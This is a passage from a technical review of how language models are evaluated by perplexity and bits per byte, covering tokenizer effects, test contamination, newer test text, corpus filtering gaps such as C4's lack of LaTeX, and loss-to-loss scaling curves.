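Bits per byte still leaves a small bias between models with different tokenizers. A model can usually produce the same string from several sequences of tokens. It might give some probability to "raining" as "rain" plus "ing" and some to "ra" plus "in" plus "ing", but the score counts only the sequence that the tokenizer produces. This slightly disadvantages models with many possible sequences for the same string. Magnusson and colleagues cite measurements in which the effect is typically below 0.5%, so it matters only for very close comparisons.

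Tokenizers also affect how much text fits in a window. If one tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and another 5, a window of 1,024 tokens holds about 4,100 bytes for one model and 5,100 for the other. The second model gets more context, and scoring per byte instead of per token does not remove that advantage. Tan and colleagues deal with this by shortening each document until it fits within 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers.

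The measure also doesn't make domains or languages comparable. The best model in Tan and colleagues' test compressed English encyclopedia articles to 6.98% of their size and articles in other languages to 6.09%. The model probably doesn't know the other languages better. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three, so the same content takes more bytes in many scripts, which lowers the score per byte.

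Because of such problems, Magnusson and colleagues prefer to train all the models with one tokenizer, and to use bits per byte only when the tokenizers have to differ.

### Sampling and averaging

Different test samples from the same domain give somewhat different scores. To measure this variation, Magnusson and colleagues scored the open model Pythia 1.4B on 20 random samples of C4 at each of several sizes. The scores varied less when the samples were larger and when the model had trained for longer. The researchers chose test sets of about 1 million tokens for each source and 100,000 for each domain.

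The number of documents matters as well as the number of tokens, because words within one document depend on each other. The WikiText-103 test set has only 60 articles, so a few unusual ones can affect the result. Books have the same problem, because 100,000 tokens may come from very few of them. This noise matters less when two models are tested on the same documents, since a difficult article usually raises both scores.

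Joining documents before cutting them into windows seems to add more noise than keeping them separate. Magnusson and colleagues tried both methods on four random selections of documents from C4. The figures below are the fully trained Pythia model's mean perplexities and their spread across the four selections.

| Size of test sample | Documents joined together | Documents scored separately |
|---|---|---|
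| 4 million tokens | 16.55 ± 0.91 | 16.14 ± 0.11 |
| 20 million tokens | 17.12 ± 1.98 | 16.17 ± 0.04 |
| 40 million tokens | 20.07 ± 3.25 | 16.18 ± 0.03 |

Magnusson and colleagues suggest that joining documents causes random cuts, whose positions depend on the lengths of the neighbouring documents. That doesn't seem enough to explain the result, because forty million tokens fill almost 20,000 windows, and the effects of random cuts should average out over so many. The joined test also used new random selections at each size, while the separate test reused the same four random seeds, and they call the evidence preliminary. The evidence is still a good reason to keep the documents in the same order for every model, particularly in the seven-dataset suite, which joins texts.

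The last step is to average the results, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it. Suppose a test set has 900,000 tokens of news and 100,000 tokens of poetry, and two models have these invented losses:

| Model | Loss on news | Loss on poetry | Perplexity over all tokens | Average of the two perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 5.0 | 24.5 | 84.2 |
| B | 3.1 | 4.5 | 25.5 | 56.1 |

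Model A is better if every token counts equally, because nine-tenths of the tokens are news, but Model B is better if each domain counts equally. Paloma uses both methods. Ordinary perplexity suits a user whose reading resembles the test mixture, while an average over domains shows when a model does very badly on a few of them. But averaging perplexities rather than losses gives extra weight to the worst domains, because perplexity grows exponentially with loss. Tan and colleagues avoid this by averaging compression rates, which are proportional to loss per byte, over their 14 categories.

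The same choice arises within a single dataset. Skeptric points out that averaging over all tokens gives long texts more weight, while averaging each text's loss first gives a short note as much weight as a long article.

### When the model has already seen the test text

The split into entropy and excess loss assumes that the test text is new to the model. A model that has memorised a passage can predict it with a loss far below the domain's entropy. Contamination, the presence of test text in the training data, can therefore give a model a lower loss than any model could achieve on text it had not seen.

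Radford and colleagues checked how much GPT-2's test sets overlapped with WebText, its training data. They put every eight-word sequence in WebText into a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. They ignored capitalization and punctuation, and kept the rate of false matches below one in 100 million. Then they calculated what percentage of each test set's eight-word sequences also occurred in WebText, and what percentage occurred in the benchmark's own training set.

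| Test set | Also in the benchmark's own training set | Also in WebText |
|---|---|---|
| PTB | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| enwik8 | 7.50% | 6.31% |
| text8 (also from Wikipedia) | 2.34% | 3.94% |
| One Billion Word | 13.19% | 3.75% |

On average, the test sets overlapped less with WebText (3.2%) than with their own training sets (5.9%), so on most benchmarks GPT-2 got no more help from repeated text than models trained on those benchmarks did. Some matches were just common phrases, but others were copies. One of the 60 test articles in WikiText-103 was also in its training set. *The Jungle Book*, from another benchmark's test set, was in WebText, and Radford and colleagues switched to a portion of that benchmark without significant overlap.

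On LAMBADA, GPT-2's perplexity was about 2 points better on passages with more than 15% overlap with its training text, but only about one passage in 200 had significant overlap. Leaving out every passage with any overlap raised the perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7. GPT-2 also scored about the same on its training text as on held-out WebText, whereas a model that relied heavily on memorising would do better on the training text. So contamination probably had little effect on GPT-2's results, although matching exact sequences misses paraphrases and lightly edited copies.

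Overlap between training and test data was a much greater problem for GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. Its training data included English Wikipedia and a far larger collection of web pages. OpenAI had tried to remove the overlaps before training, but a bug left some in place, and training the model again would have cost too much. The training data contained all four of the Wikipedia tests used for GPT-2 and a large part of One Billion Word, so OpenAI dropped those five tests. It kept PTB, whose articles are older than the modern web, and the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, achieved a perplexity of 20.5 on it. OpenAI also reported results on LAMBADA, although a significant minority of its passages seemed to be in the training data, because the company's analysis found that this had a negligible effect on the score.

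Small research models have a similar problem, because OpenWebText, unlike WebText, may contain some of the WikiText articles in the seven-dataset suite. Comparisons between models trained on the same copy of OpenWebText are safer, since all of them could have memorised the same articles.

Researchers who train their own models can remove the test text first. For Paloma, Magnusson and colleagues deleted every training document that shared a paragraph with the test data, ignoring paragraphs of fewer than 13 words or symbols. This removed 0.01% of the documents in C4 and 2.75% of those in the Pile. The method is especially likely to remove long documents that others often quote, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which is acceptable in an experiment but not in a model for the public. They did not apply it to code, where short lines often recur by coincidence.

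### Testing on newer text

Researchers can test existing models on text written after the training data was collected. Li and colleagues gathered text from 2017 to 2023, including monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles, and tested 14 models on it. Most of the training data for LLaMA, the first generation of Meta's Llama models, dates from 2017 to 2020. The figures are compression rates on the Wikipedia articles.

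| Model | Versions from 2017–2022 | Versions from 2023 | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7.42% | 7.75% | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-13B | 6.41% | 6.98% | 0.57 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.57% | 4.67% | 1.10 |

All three models did worse on the later versions, and the largest model's score worsened the most. This would be expected if large models memorise more of their training text. The table probably understates the effect, because it compares versions of the same articles, and a 2023 version keeps much of its older text.

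A model can score worse on new text without having memorised the old text, because it can't have learned the names and events of a year it has no data from. The text itself may also become harder to predict. As a rough check on this, Li and colleagues included gzip, a compression program that exploits repetition and has no knowledge of language. Gzip did slightly better on the 2023 Wikipedia versions than on the earlier ones, so the articles had not become less repetitive. It did somewhat worse on newer BBC news, so part of the models' decline on news may come from the articles themselves. Most models did as well on arXiv papers from 2023 as on older ones, or slightly better. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because academic style changes little.

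Tan and colleagues have turned the idea into a regularly renewed test. For the July 2026 edition, they collected newly published fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. They filtered out very short or garbled samples, removed near-duplicates and kept 500 samples in each of 14 categories. This is a much better safeguard than a fixed benchmark from 2016, but it isn't complete. Developers don't always disclose when their training data ends, and recently dated text may contain older material. New programs, for example, often reuse existing code. The texts are also public, so later models may train on them, and the test will then need new ones.

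Tan and colleagues cite studies in which contamination raised models' scores but seldom changed their ranking. Contamination is more of a problem when comparing one model's scores across domains, because a low perplexity on Wikipedia and a high one on new fiction may reflect what was in the model's training data more than how hard each domain is for it to predict.

### Five controls for a fair comparison

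Magnusson and colleagues recommend five controls for comparing models by perplexity:

1. Remove the test text from the training data, including passages inside longer documents.
2. Train the models on the same data in the same order where possible, because the text a model saw most recently can have more influence on it. This also requires the same tokenizer, window length and random seed, since training examples are usually stretches of joined documents.
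3. Use test samples large enough to keep random variation small, with about the same number of tokens from each domain.
4. Use the same vocabulary for every model, or bits per byte where that is impossible.
5. Prepare and score the text in the same way. Paloma scores each document separately and splits long ones into windows that do not overlap.

They also advise reporting the number of parameters and training tokens, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a larger model or longer training for that of a better method. If training is unfinished, the models should be compared at the same point in their schedules, because loss often falls faster near the end, as adjustments to the weights get smaller.

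Only someone who trains the models can control the training data and its order. Anyone comparing published models can still use the same test sample and scoring method for every model, report scores in bits per byte, and choose text newer than all of the models' training data.

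## What does training on a single web corpus leave out?

Published models usually differ in size, design and length of training as well as in training data, so their scores alone can't show what a particular corpus lacks. To find out, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training corpus and score them all on the same text. Magnusson and colleagues did this with Paloma, their benchmark of 546 domains.

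### How Paloma divides up text

Paloma covers English and computer code. Magnusson and colleagues built it by dividing 16 existing collections as finely as the metadata allowed, for example by website, forum or programming language.

| Kind of collection | Sources |
|---|---|
| Common training and test corpora | C4, mC4-en, RefinedWeb, RedPajama, Dolma, WikiText-103, PTB |
| Finely divided collections | Wikipedia by subject, academic papers by field, C4 by website, Reddit by forum, code by programming language |
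| Dialects | Tweets in African American and white American English |
| Fringe communities | Gab, 4chan, forums of the "manosphere" (anti-feminist men's groups) |

The website, forum and code collections each cover about 100 of the largest categories, so together they supply more than half of the 546 domains. Nearly a fifth of the domains are programming languages. A model that has never learned code will therefore do badly on an average over domains, however well it predicts English.

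### Six models, six corpora

Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus, using the controls they recommend for such comparisons. Three of the corpora contain only pages from Common Crawl: C4, mC4-en (the English part of a multilingual corpus built in a similar way) and RefinedWeb (filtered more strictly than C4). The other three mix web pages with code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles: the Pile, RedPajama (an open imitation of the training data of Meta's LLaMA) and Dolma (from the Allen Institute for AI).

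The three web-only models had much higher perplexity than the three mixed-corpus models on some sources. The gaps were large where the text contained code or LaTeX, the typesetting language most arXiv authors use. In some domains the gaps grew during training because the web-only models' perplexity did not fall steadily.

The highest perplexity was 391,171 (a loss of 12.9 nats per token), which the C4 model scored on RedPajama's arXiv papers, which are LaTeX source files. This is worse than guessing evenly over the vocabulary, which would have given a perplexity of about 50,000.

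A model can only do worse than giving every token the same probability if it gives extremely low probabilities to tokens that occur. C4's filters make this likely for LaTeX. To get rid of stray code, C4's builders discarded every page that contained a curly bracket, and LaTeX uses curly brackets in most of its commands (a half is `\frac{1}{2}`), so a model trained on C4 has almost never had to predict one. Excess loss has no upper limit. If brackets made up a tenth of the tokens in a paper and the model gave each of them a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, they would add 4.1 nats to the average loss and multiply the perplexity by about 60, even if the model predicted everything else well.

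This would also explain why more training sometimes didn't help. As a model fits a corpus without brackets more closely, it assigns brackets a probability closer to zero.

Magnusson and colleagues propose a similar cause for all three web-only models. The builders of each corpus ran all of its text through one set of filters, which removed whole kinds of text such as LaTeX and code. This explanation is plausible, especially for C4, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the mixed corpora also differ from the web-only ones in their sources.

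The gap also has more to do with format than with scientific content. The same C4 model had a perplexity of only 14 on Paloma's other collection of academic papers, which was prepared differently. It could predict scientific prose quite well once the LaTeX was removed. Someone who saw only the first score might have wrongly concluded that C4 teaches a model nothing about physics or mathematics.

One such score can also dominate an average. RedPajama has seven domains, so a perplexity of 391,171 on one of them puts their unweighted average above 55,880, whatever the model scores on the other six.

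The mixed-corpus models had trained on text from many of these sources, which explains part of their advantage. RedPajama's arXiv papers are in-distribution for the model trained on RedPajama, and all three mixed corpora contain code. The experiment shows that models do worse on kinds of text left out of their training data, but not that a varied corpus helps a model with kinds of text it has never seen. Testing that would require a domain missing from all six corpora.

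### Filtered and unfiltered web text

An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the filters. Gao and colleagues trained three identical 1.3-billion-parameter models, each on 40 GB of text. The first was trained on the Pile, the second on the English part of CC-100 (a filtered version of Common Crawl), and the third on raw Common Crawl filtered only for English. They removed passages that overlapped with the test text. These are some of the scores, in bits per byte.

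| Test text | Trained on the Pile | Trained on CC-100 | Trained on raw Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Pile | 0.943 | 1.329 | 1.128 |
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.029 |
| Wikipedia | 0.896 | 1.181 | 1.025 |
| US court opinions | 0.698 | 1.022 | 0.947 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 0.633 | 1.131 | 0.912 |
| arXiv papers | 0.795 | 1.816 | 1.264 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.560 | 1.651 | 0.930 |
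| Film and television subtitles | 1.091 | 1.183 | 1.214 |

The Pile model does best on every dataset, but the test text comes from the Pile, so it has the advantage of having trained on similar text, as Paloma's mixed-corpus models do. The comparison between the other two models is more informative. Neither of their corpora includes a special collection of papers or code, yet the model trained on raw web text did better than the one trained on filtered web text on 21 of the Pile's 22 datasets, all but subtitles. On code, the filtered-text model was 0.72 bits per byte worse than the raw-text model, almost twice the 0.37 gap between the raw-text model and the Pile model.

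Gao and colleagues suspect the way CC-100 was filtered. Its builders trained a language model on Wikipedia, used it to score each document, and discarded documents whose perplexity was too high or too low. This filter removes the text least like an encyclopedia, which would include most code and LaTeX. Gao and colleagues did not test the filter's effect separately, and CC-100 differs from the raw crawl in other ways, such as the removal of duplicate paragraphs.

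Filtering looked like an improvement on the two traditional benchmarks in the same experiment. The CC-100 model had a perplexity of 8.27 on WikiText, against 11.75 for the raw-text model, and 11.78 on LAMBADA, against 19.84 for the raw-text model and 12.78 for the Pile model. Testing on those two benchmarks alone would have favored the filter. However, the CC-100 model did worse than the raw-text model on the Pile's own Wikipedia articles. WikiText also consists of Wikipedia text, so the reversal may come from how the articles were prepared.

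### A larger model with the same gaps

Making the model bigger doesn't necessarily make up for missing text. Gao and colleagues looked for gaps in GPT-3, whose training data consisted mostly of web pages and books. To allow for differences in entropy between domains, they used their own 1.3-billion-parameter Pile model as a yardstick. For each domain they calculated

shortfall = (GPT-3's loss on the domain − GPT-3's loss on OpenWebText2) − (the Pile model's loss on the domain − the Pile model's loss on OpenWebText2)

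OpenWebText2 is an extended version of OpenWebText and resembles what GPT-3 trained on. The shortfall is how much better GPT-3 does than the Pile model on OpenWebText2, minus how much better it does on the domain in question, so the entropy of each text cancels out. The figures below are in bits per byte, calculated from the published scores of the largest GPT-3 model.

| Test text | Pile model | GPT-3 | GPT-3's improvement | Shortfall |
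|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | 0.994 | 0.624 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Books | 1.073 | 0.705 | 0.368 | 0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.896 | 0.595 | 0.301 | 0.069 |
| US court opinions | 0.698 | 0.601 | 0.097 | 0.272 |
| arXiv papers | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.024 | 0.345 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.560 | 0.564 | −0.004 | 0.373 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.633 | 0.654 | −0.021 | 0.391 |
| Generated mathematics problems | 1.521 | 2.023 | −0.502 | 0.872 |

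GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the Pile model. It was far better on web pages, books and Wikipedia, all of which it had trained on. The two models performed about equally on arXiv papers and code, and GPT-3 was much worse on mathematics problems. The shortfalls are rough estimates, because GPT-3 may have trained on some of the pages in OpenWebText2, which would exaggerate its improvement there and so inflate the shortfalls on all the other datasets. But this overlap can't explain why the much smaller Pile model matched or beat GPT-3 on code and biomedical papers.

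### Gaps between fields and between sources

Domains like "papers" and "Wikipedia" are still broad. Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022) built a finer collection, *M2D2*, from which Paloma takes two of its sources. They sorted Wikipedia articles by Wikipedia's own categories and academic papers mostly by their arXiv categories, which gave 145 narrow domains in 22 broader fields. Computing, for instance, is part of technology and applied sciences. Each test set has at least a million tokens and contains only pages that belong to a single domain at that level. The article on biotechnology counts as both biology and engineering, so they left it out of the test sets.

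Reid and colleagues scored the smallest GPT-2 model on these domains, then trained copies of it further on one field at a time. Before this extra training, its average perplexity was 26.5 on the Wikipedia domains and 29.2 on the papers, a difference of only 0.10 nats. Training on a whole field lowered perplexity by 5.8 points on Wikipedia and 12.7 on papers, or about 0.25 and 0.57 nats. Because the trained copies act as specialists, these gains are lower limits on GPT-2's excess loss. By this measure, the web-trained model was missing more than twice as much on papers as on Wikipedia, despite its similar initial scores.

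The differences between academic fields are larger still.

| Papers in | Perplexity of GPT-2 | Perplexity after training on the field | Reduction in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.1 | 9.2 | 1.04 |
| Philosophy | 32.9 | 24.4 | 0.30 |
| Art | 35.1 | 27.7 | 0.24 |

Of the three kinds of text, GPT-2 had its lowest perplexity on mathematics papers but also its largest shortfall, 1.04 nats. Mathematical writing is highly predictable to a model that knows its conventions, and GPT-2 evidently learned few of them from WebText. Some of the shortfall may reflect notation and formatting rather than mathematical content, as with the LaTeX in Paloma.

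Reid and colleagues also used the models with extra training to test whether a text's subject or its source matters more. They tested each model on text about the same field from the other source. For example, they tested the model trained on Wikipedia's mathematics articles with mathematics papers. They compared each model's results with those of models trained on other fields from the same source as the test text.

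| Test text | Perplexity after training on the same subject in Wikipedia | Average perplexity after training on papers in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 19.6 | 15.1 |
| Computer science papers | 26.8 | 21.5 |
| Physics papers | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| Philosophy papers | 33.4 | 42.4 |
| Art papers | 35.3 | 47.1 |

In the three scientific fields, training on papers about other subjects prepared a model better for a field's papers than training on Wikipedia articles about that field. When the test text was Wikipedia articles, training on Wikipedia articles about other subjects worked better than training on papers about the same subject in all five comparisons. The averages for art and philosophy papers don't follow this pattern, but the other fields in those averages are mostly sciences. Training on philosophy papers gave a perplexity of 30.4 on art papers, lower than training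 on Wikipedia's articles about culture and the arts. A web corpus can therefore cover a subject thoroughly and still leave a model poorly prepared for specialist writing about it.

Reid and colleagues go further and write that training on the other source always left the model worse than plain GPT-2. By their own figures, this is not true for mathematics, where training on Wikipedia articles lowered the perplexity on papers from 26.1 to 19.6. They also found that models did better on domains that shared more common words with their training text. This held for nouns, verbs and adjectives, so transfer seems to be associated with shared vocabulary in general, not just technical terms.

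### How text goes missing before the filters

Some kinds of text never reach a web corpus's filters. Web corpora usually start from HTML pages, while papers and reports often circulate as PDFs. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes how Hugging Face researchers practically exhausted Common Crawl's HTML while building two generations of FineWeb, the parent corpus of FineWeb-Edu, and then turned to the PDFs in the same archive.

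The next step is extraction, in which a program separates a page's text from its menus and markup. An extractor that works well on ordinary articles can ruin formulas and code. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) added web pages containing code to models' training data. When jusText extracted the text, the added pages made the models worse at writing programs. Two other extractors, resiliparse and trafilatura, did about as well as each other. The pages were of the same kind in each case, so the harm came from how jusText processed them.

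*OpenWebMath* (2023), a dataset of mathematical web pages, warns that badly extracted LaTeX can make a good page look improbable to a language model, and a perplexity filter will then discard it. A corpus can therefore lose mathematics that its builders never meant to exclude, and nobody inspecting the finished corpus would notice, because the remaining text looks clean.

### Newer web corpora

Recent web corpora rely heavily on classifiers. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes how developers train a classifier to distinguish a small set of high-quality documents from ordinary crawled text, then keep the crawled documents that score highest. This can remove even more text than C4's rules do. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used corpus of this type, keeps only about 1% of the crawl.

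Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how such filtering affects models. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. A filter for English kept 28.2% of the tokens, a copy of RefinedWeb's filters kept 13%, and DCLM-Baseline's full procedure kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, making many passes through the data, and averaged the loss over C4, FineWeb-Edu and the machine-written texts of Cosmopedia.

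The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when models were trained with little computation. But with enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on it than on any of the five filtered versions. The lowest loss, 3.37 nats, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever benefiting in the same way. Mohri and colleagues suggest that only large models have room to handle bad text with parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest.

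Large models could learn even from text that looks useless. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better than it did without them, except with the largest amount of shuffled text, where training had not yet levelled off. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to occur together.

This result is stronger evidence against filtering because the discarded pages helped even on clean web prose, the kind of text that filters are designed to keep. But the filtered versions were also much smaller. DCLM-Baseline's procedure left only about 14 million tokens, so the models had to train on them many times. The experiment shows that discarding text can be wasteful when data is scarce. It doesn't show that an unfiltered token is worth as much as a filtered one, and it didn't directly test code or LaTeX.

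This result is not a reason for developers to stop filtering now. With 670 million tokens, training on the unfiltered sample took about one pass to outperform training on text selected by RefinedWeb's filters, but with 10 billion tokens it took about ten. Extrapolating to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs.

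*LLMs on the Line* (2025) comes closer to repeating Paloma's comparison. It takes models trained on FineWeb-Edu, C4 or the Pile and measures their loss on all three, as well as on RefinedWeb and SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. The choice of training data substantially changed how loss on one corpus related to loss on the others. This agrees with Paloma, but the main results in *LLMs on the Line* average loss over whole corpora, which can hide a failure on one kind of text, such as LaTeX.

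Scores on a corpus's own held-out text are even less useful for this purpose. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that, at every size, models trained on FineWeb-Edu reach a lower loss on their own corpus than models trained on FineWeb do on theirs. It attributes this to educational filtering, which lowers the entropy of the text, so the lower loss doesn't mean that FineWeb-Edu makes a better model.

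Most other recent comparisons of web corpora measure task performance instead of loss. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu led to better results on tests of school and academic knowledge, while DCLM, which has more conversational text, did better on two tests of common sense. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between models trained on RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and the share of code in the training data mattered more. Both results fit the idea that a corpus prepares a model for the kinds of text it contains, but they don't show whether the newer corpora leave gaps as extreme as C4's.

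The models needed to check this already exist. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) released models trained on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters. The corpora include C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline, and versions of Dolma with and without its code. The paper ranks the corpora by accuracy on ten question-answering tests. Scoring models trained on the two versions of Dolma on Paloma's programming languages would show how leaving out code affects perplexity on code when the rest of the mixture stays the same.

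## Does lower loss on the training corpus bring lower loss on other text?

A model that predicts its training corpus better also predicts most other text better, and researchers can forecast by how much. A low perplexity on unfamiliar text may therefore show only that the model is better in general. Failures like those of models trained on C4 to predict LaTeX are extreme cases.

### A roughly constant offset

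In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, an extended version of WebText with about 23 billion tokens. They tested the models on held-out WebText2, two collections of books, English Wikipedia and Common Crawl. As the models grew, their loss on the other texts fell in parallel with their loss on WebText2, "with a roughly constant offset in the loss".

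A constant difference in loss is a constant ratio in perplexity. If the difference were 0.3 nats, every model's perplexity on the other text would be 1.35 times its perplexity on WebText2. According to the formula Kaplan and colleagues fitted, loss on WebText2 falls from about 4.0 nats for a model with a million parameters to 2.3 for one with 1.5 billion, which lowers perplexity from 55 to 10. With the 0.3-nat difference, perplexity on the other text would fall from about 75 to 13.5.

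Kaplan and colleagues elsewhere describe the offset as "small and very slowly growing", so a little of each improvement on the training corpus did not carry over to other text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also examines whether anything besides the loss on WebText2 affected the loss on other text. The stage of training did not. A large model partway through training did about as well on other text as a smaller, fully trained model with the same WebText2 loss. Among models with about 1.5 billion parameters, depth didn't matter either. One 12-layer model overfitted on one of the book collections, so the paper uses its score from earlier in training. Other experiments did not show this overfitting.

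Part of the offset, which Kaplan and colleagues call a penalty for transfer, is the difference in entropy between the texts, so a very formulaic text could have a negative offset. A text's entropy is the same for every model, so the parallel curves mean that excess loss fell by about the same number of nats on the other texts as on WebText2. The other texts did not include collections of code or scientific papers, where web-trained models have the largest gaps.

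### Loss-to-loss curves

In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues used more varied text. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six corpora. Four of the corpora are general collections (FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus), one is mathematical (Proof Pile 2) and one is code (StarCoder). They then scored each model on the other corpora.

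For each pair of corpora, plotting every model's loss on one against its loss on the other gives a loss-to-loss curve. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a shifted power law fits these curves well:

loss on other text ≈ K × (loss on training corpus − E)^κ + F

- E is the floor on the training corpus, the loss that models trained on it would approach with unlimited size and data.
- F is the floor on the other text for models trained on the same corpus as before.
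- K is a multiplier. A larger K means that each improvement on the training corpus brings a larger improvement on the other text.
- κ (kappa) is an exponent that sets how the curve bends. At κ = 1 it is a straight line.

To find the two floors, they fitted a formula for how loss falls with model size and training tokens to each text separately, and used the value the loss approaches as both increase as that text's floor. That left only K and κ to fit to the curve itself.

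They tested the curves by training a larger model on each corpus. Each model had 3.3 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computation to train as the largest model used to fit the curves. The curves predicted these larger models' losses well.

Most of the curves between text corpora are close to straight lines, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues. The curves from corpora with little or no code to StarCoder flatten as loss falls, which means κ is greater than 1. If K is 1 and κ is 2, lowering the loss on web text from 1 nat above its floor to 0.5 above would lower the loss on code by 0.75 nats, but removing the remaining 0.5 nats would lower the loss on code by only 0.25.

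Progress on web text also helps with code, which is perhaps more surprising. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that this is because code contains a good deal of English, or because some general skill, such as learning patterns from the context, helps with both. They did not test these explanations.

### The floor on other text

A model with unlimited size and data would learn the true probabilities of its training corpus and have no excess loss there. It would still have excess loss on text with different probabilities, and more data from the same corpus could not remove it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this when they extrapolated their loss curves. Even at the end of the curve, a model trained on one corpus had a higher loss on a second corpus, sometimes much higher, than training on the second corpus could reach. This was true even of SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus, which seem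 similar.

The lowest achievable loss doesn't have to be high on every unfamiliar domain. If a web corpus includes some novels, an ideal model could recognise a novel from its opening sentences and predict the rest accordingly. The problem is greatest for text that the corpus hardly contains.

HellaSwag is a test about how everyday scenes continue. The fitted floors for loss on the correct ending show how much the training corpus matters.

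| Training corpus | Floor on HellaSwag (nats) |
|---|---|
| FineWeb | 2.08 |
| SlimPajama | 2.08 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 2.10 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.12 |
| Proof Pile 2 (mathematics) | 2.39 |
| StarCoder (code) | 2.48 |

If these estimates are right, a model trained only on StarCoder would always do at least 0.4 nats per token worse than a very large model trained on FineWeb. But the floors are extrapolated, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues call them fundamentally difficult to estimate and expect them to be the main source of error when the curves fail.

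An invented example makes the consequences easier to see. Let K and κ both be 1, with a floor of 1.8 nats on the training corpus and 2.6 on some other text. The formula then reduces to a constant offset of 0.8 nats:

loss on other text = (loss on training corpus − 1.8) + 2.6 = loss on training corpus + 0.8

| Loss on training corpus | Loss on other text | Perplexity on training corpus | Perplexity on other text |
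|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 4.6 | 44.7 | 99.5 |
| 2.8 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 36.6 |
| 2.3 | 3.1 | 10.0 | 22.2 |
| 1.8 (floor) | 2.6 (floor) | 6.0 | 13.5 |

The gap in nats is the same in the third row as in the first, so the fall in the perplexity gap from 55 to 12 doesn't show that better models are overcoming the distribution shift. If a model trained directly on the other text could reach 2.1 nats, the web-trained model would remain at least 0.5 nats worse at any size.

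### What moves the curve

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one design and one training recipe. *LLMs on the Line* tested whether other choices would change the curve, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). The baseline was a Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The study changed one factor at a time and measured the area between the old and new curves, in bits per byte, over losses from 0 to 2.

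| Factor | Variants tested | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | FineWeb-Edu, C4, the Pile | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Attention-based (Llama, GPT), Mamba | 0.02 |
| Model size | 59 to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, its schedule, weight decay | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | About 50,000 or 128,000 tokens | 0.01 |

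Changing the training corpus shifted the curve about ten times as much as changing anything else. Even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly. Architecture had little effect, which is striking because Mamba is recurrent, while Llama and GPT use attention.

*LLMs on the Line* uses question-answering tasks such as HellaSwag as its "test" sets and scores them by the model's loss on the right answer, which is different from both perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy. On one science test, for example, Mamba's loss followed a smooth curve although its accuracy never rose above chance. Curves for tasks may also be less dependable than these results suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data and found that a linear trend between training loss and task performance fitted closely in only 39% of cases.

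But *LLMs on the Line* also compares losses on ordinary text. These are the scores of its Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters, after about 8 billion tokens of training. The paper uses a version of the Pile without copyrighted text.

| Trained on | Design | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Loss on RefinedWeb | Loss on SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.74 | 3.72 |
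| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 4.05 | 3.82 | 3.57 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 4.13 | 3.85 | 3.61 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.77 | 3.49 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.76 | 3.50 |

Changing the training corpus changes the loss on the Pile by more than a nat, while changing the design changes it by at most 0.13. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same loss on their own corpus, but Mamba's perplexity on the Pile is 14% higher. That difference is not negligible, since papers proposing new designs often report gains of about this size. The slightly smaller models show the same pattern, with gaps between the designs of 0.17 nats after training on FineWeb-Edu, 0.10 after C4 and 0.01 after the Pile. Design therefore seems to matter most on text unlike the training corpus, although these results cover only one pair of designs.

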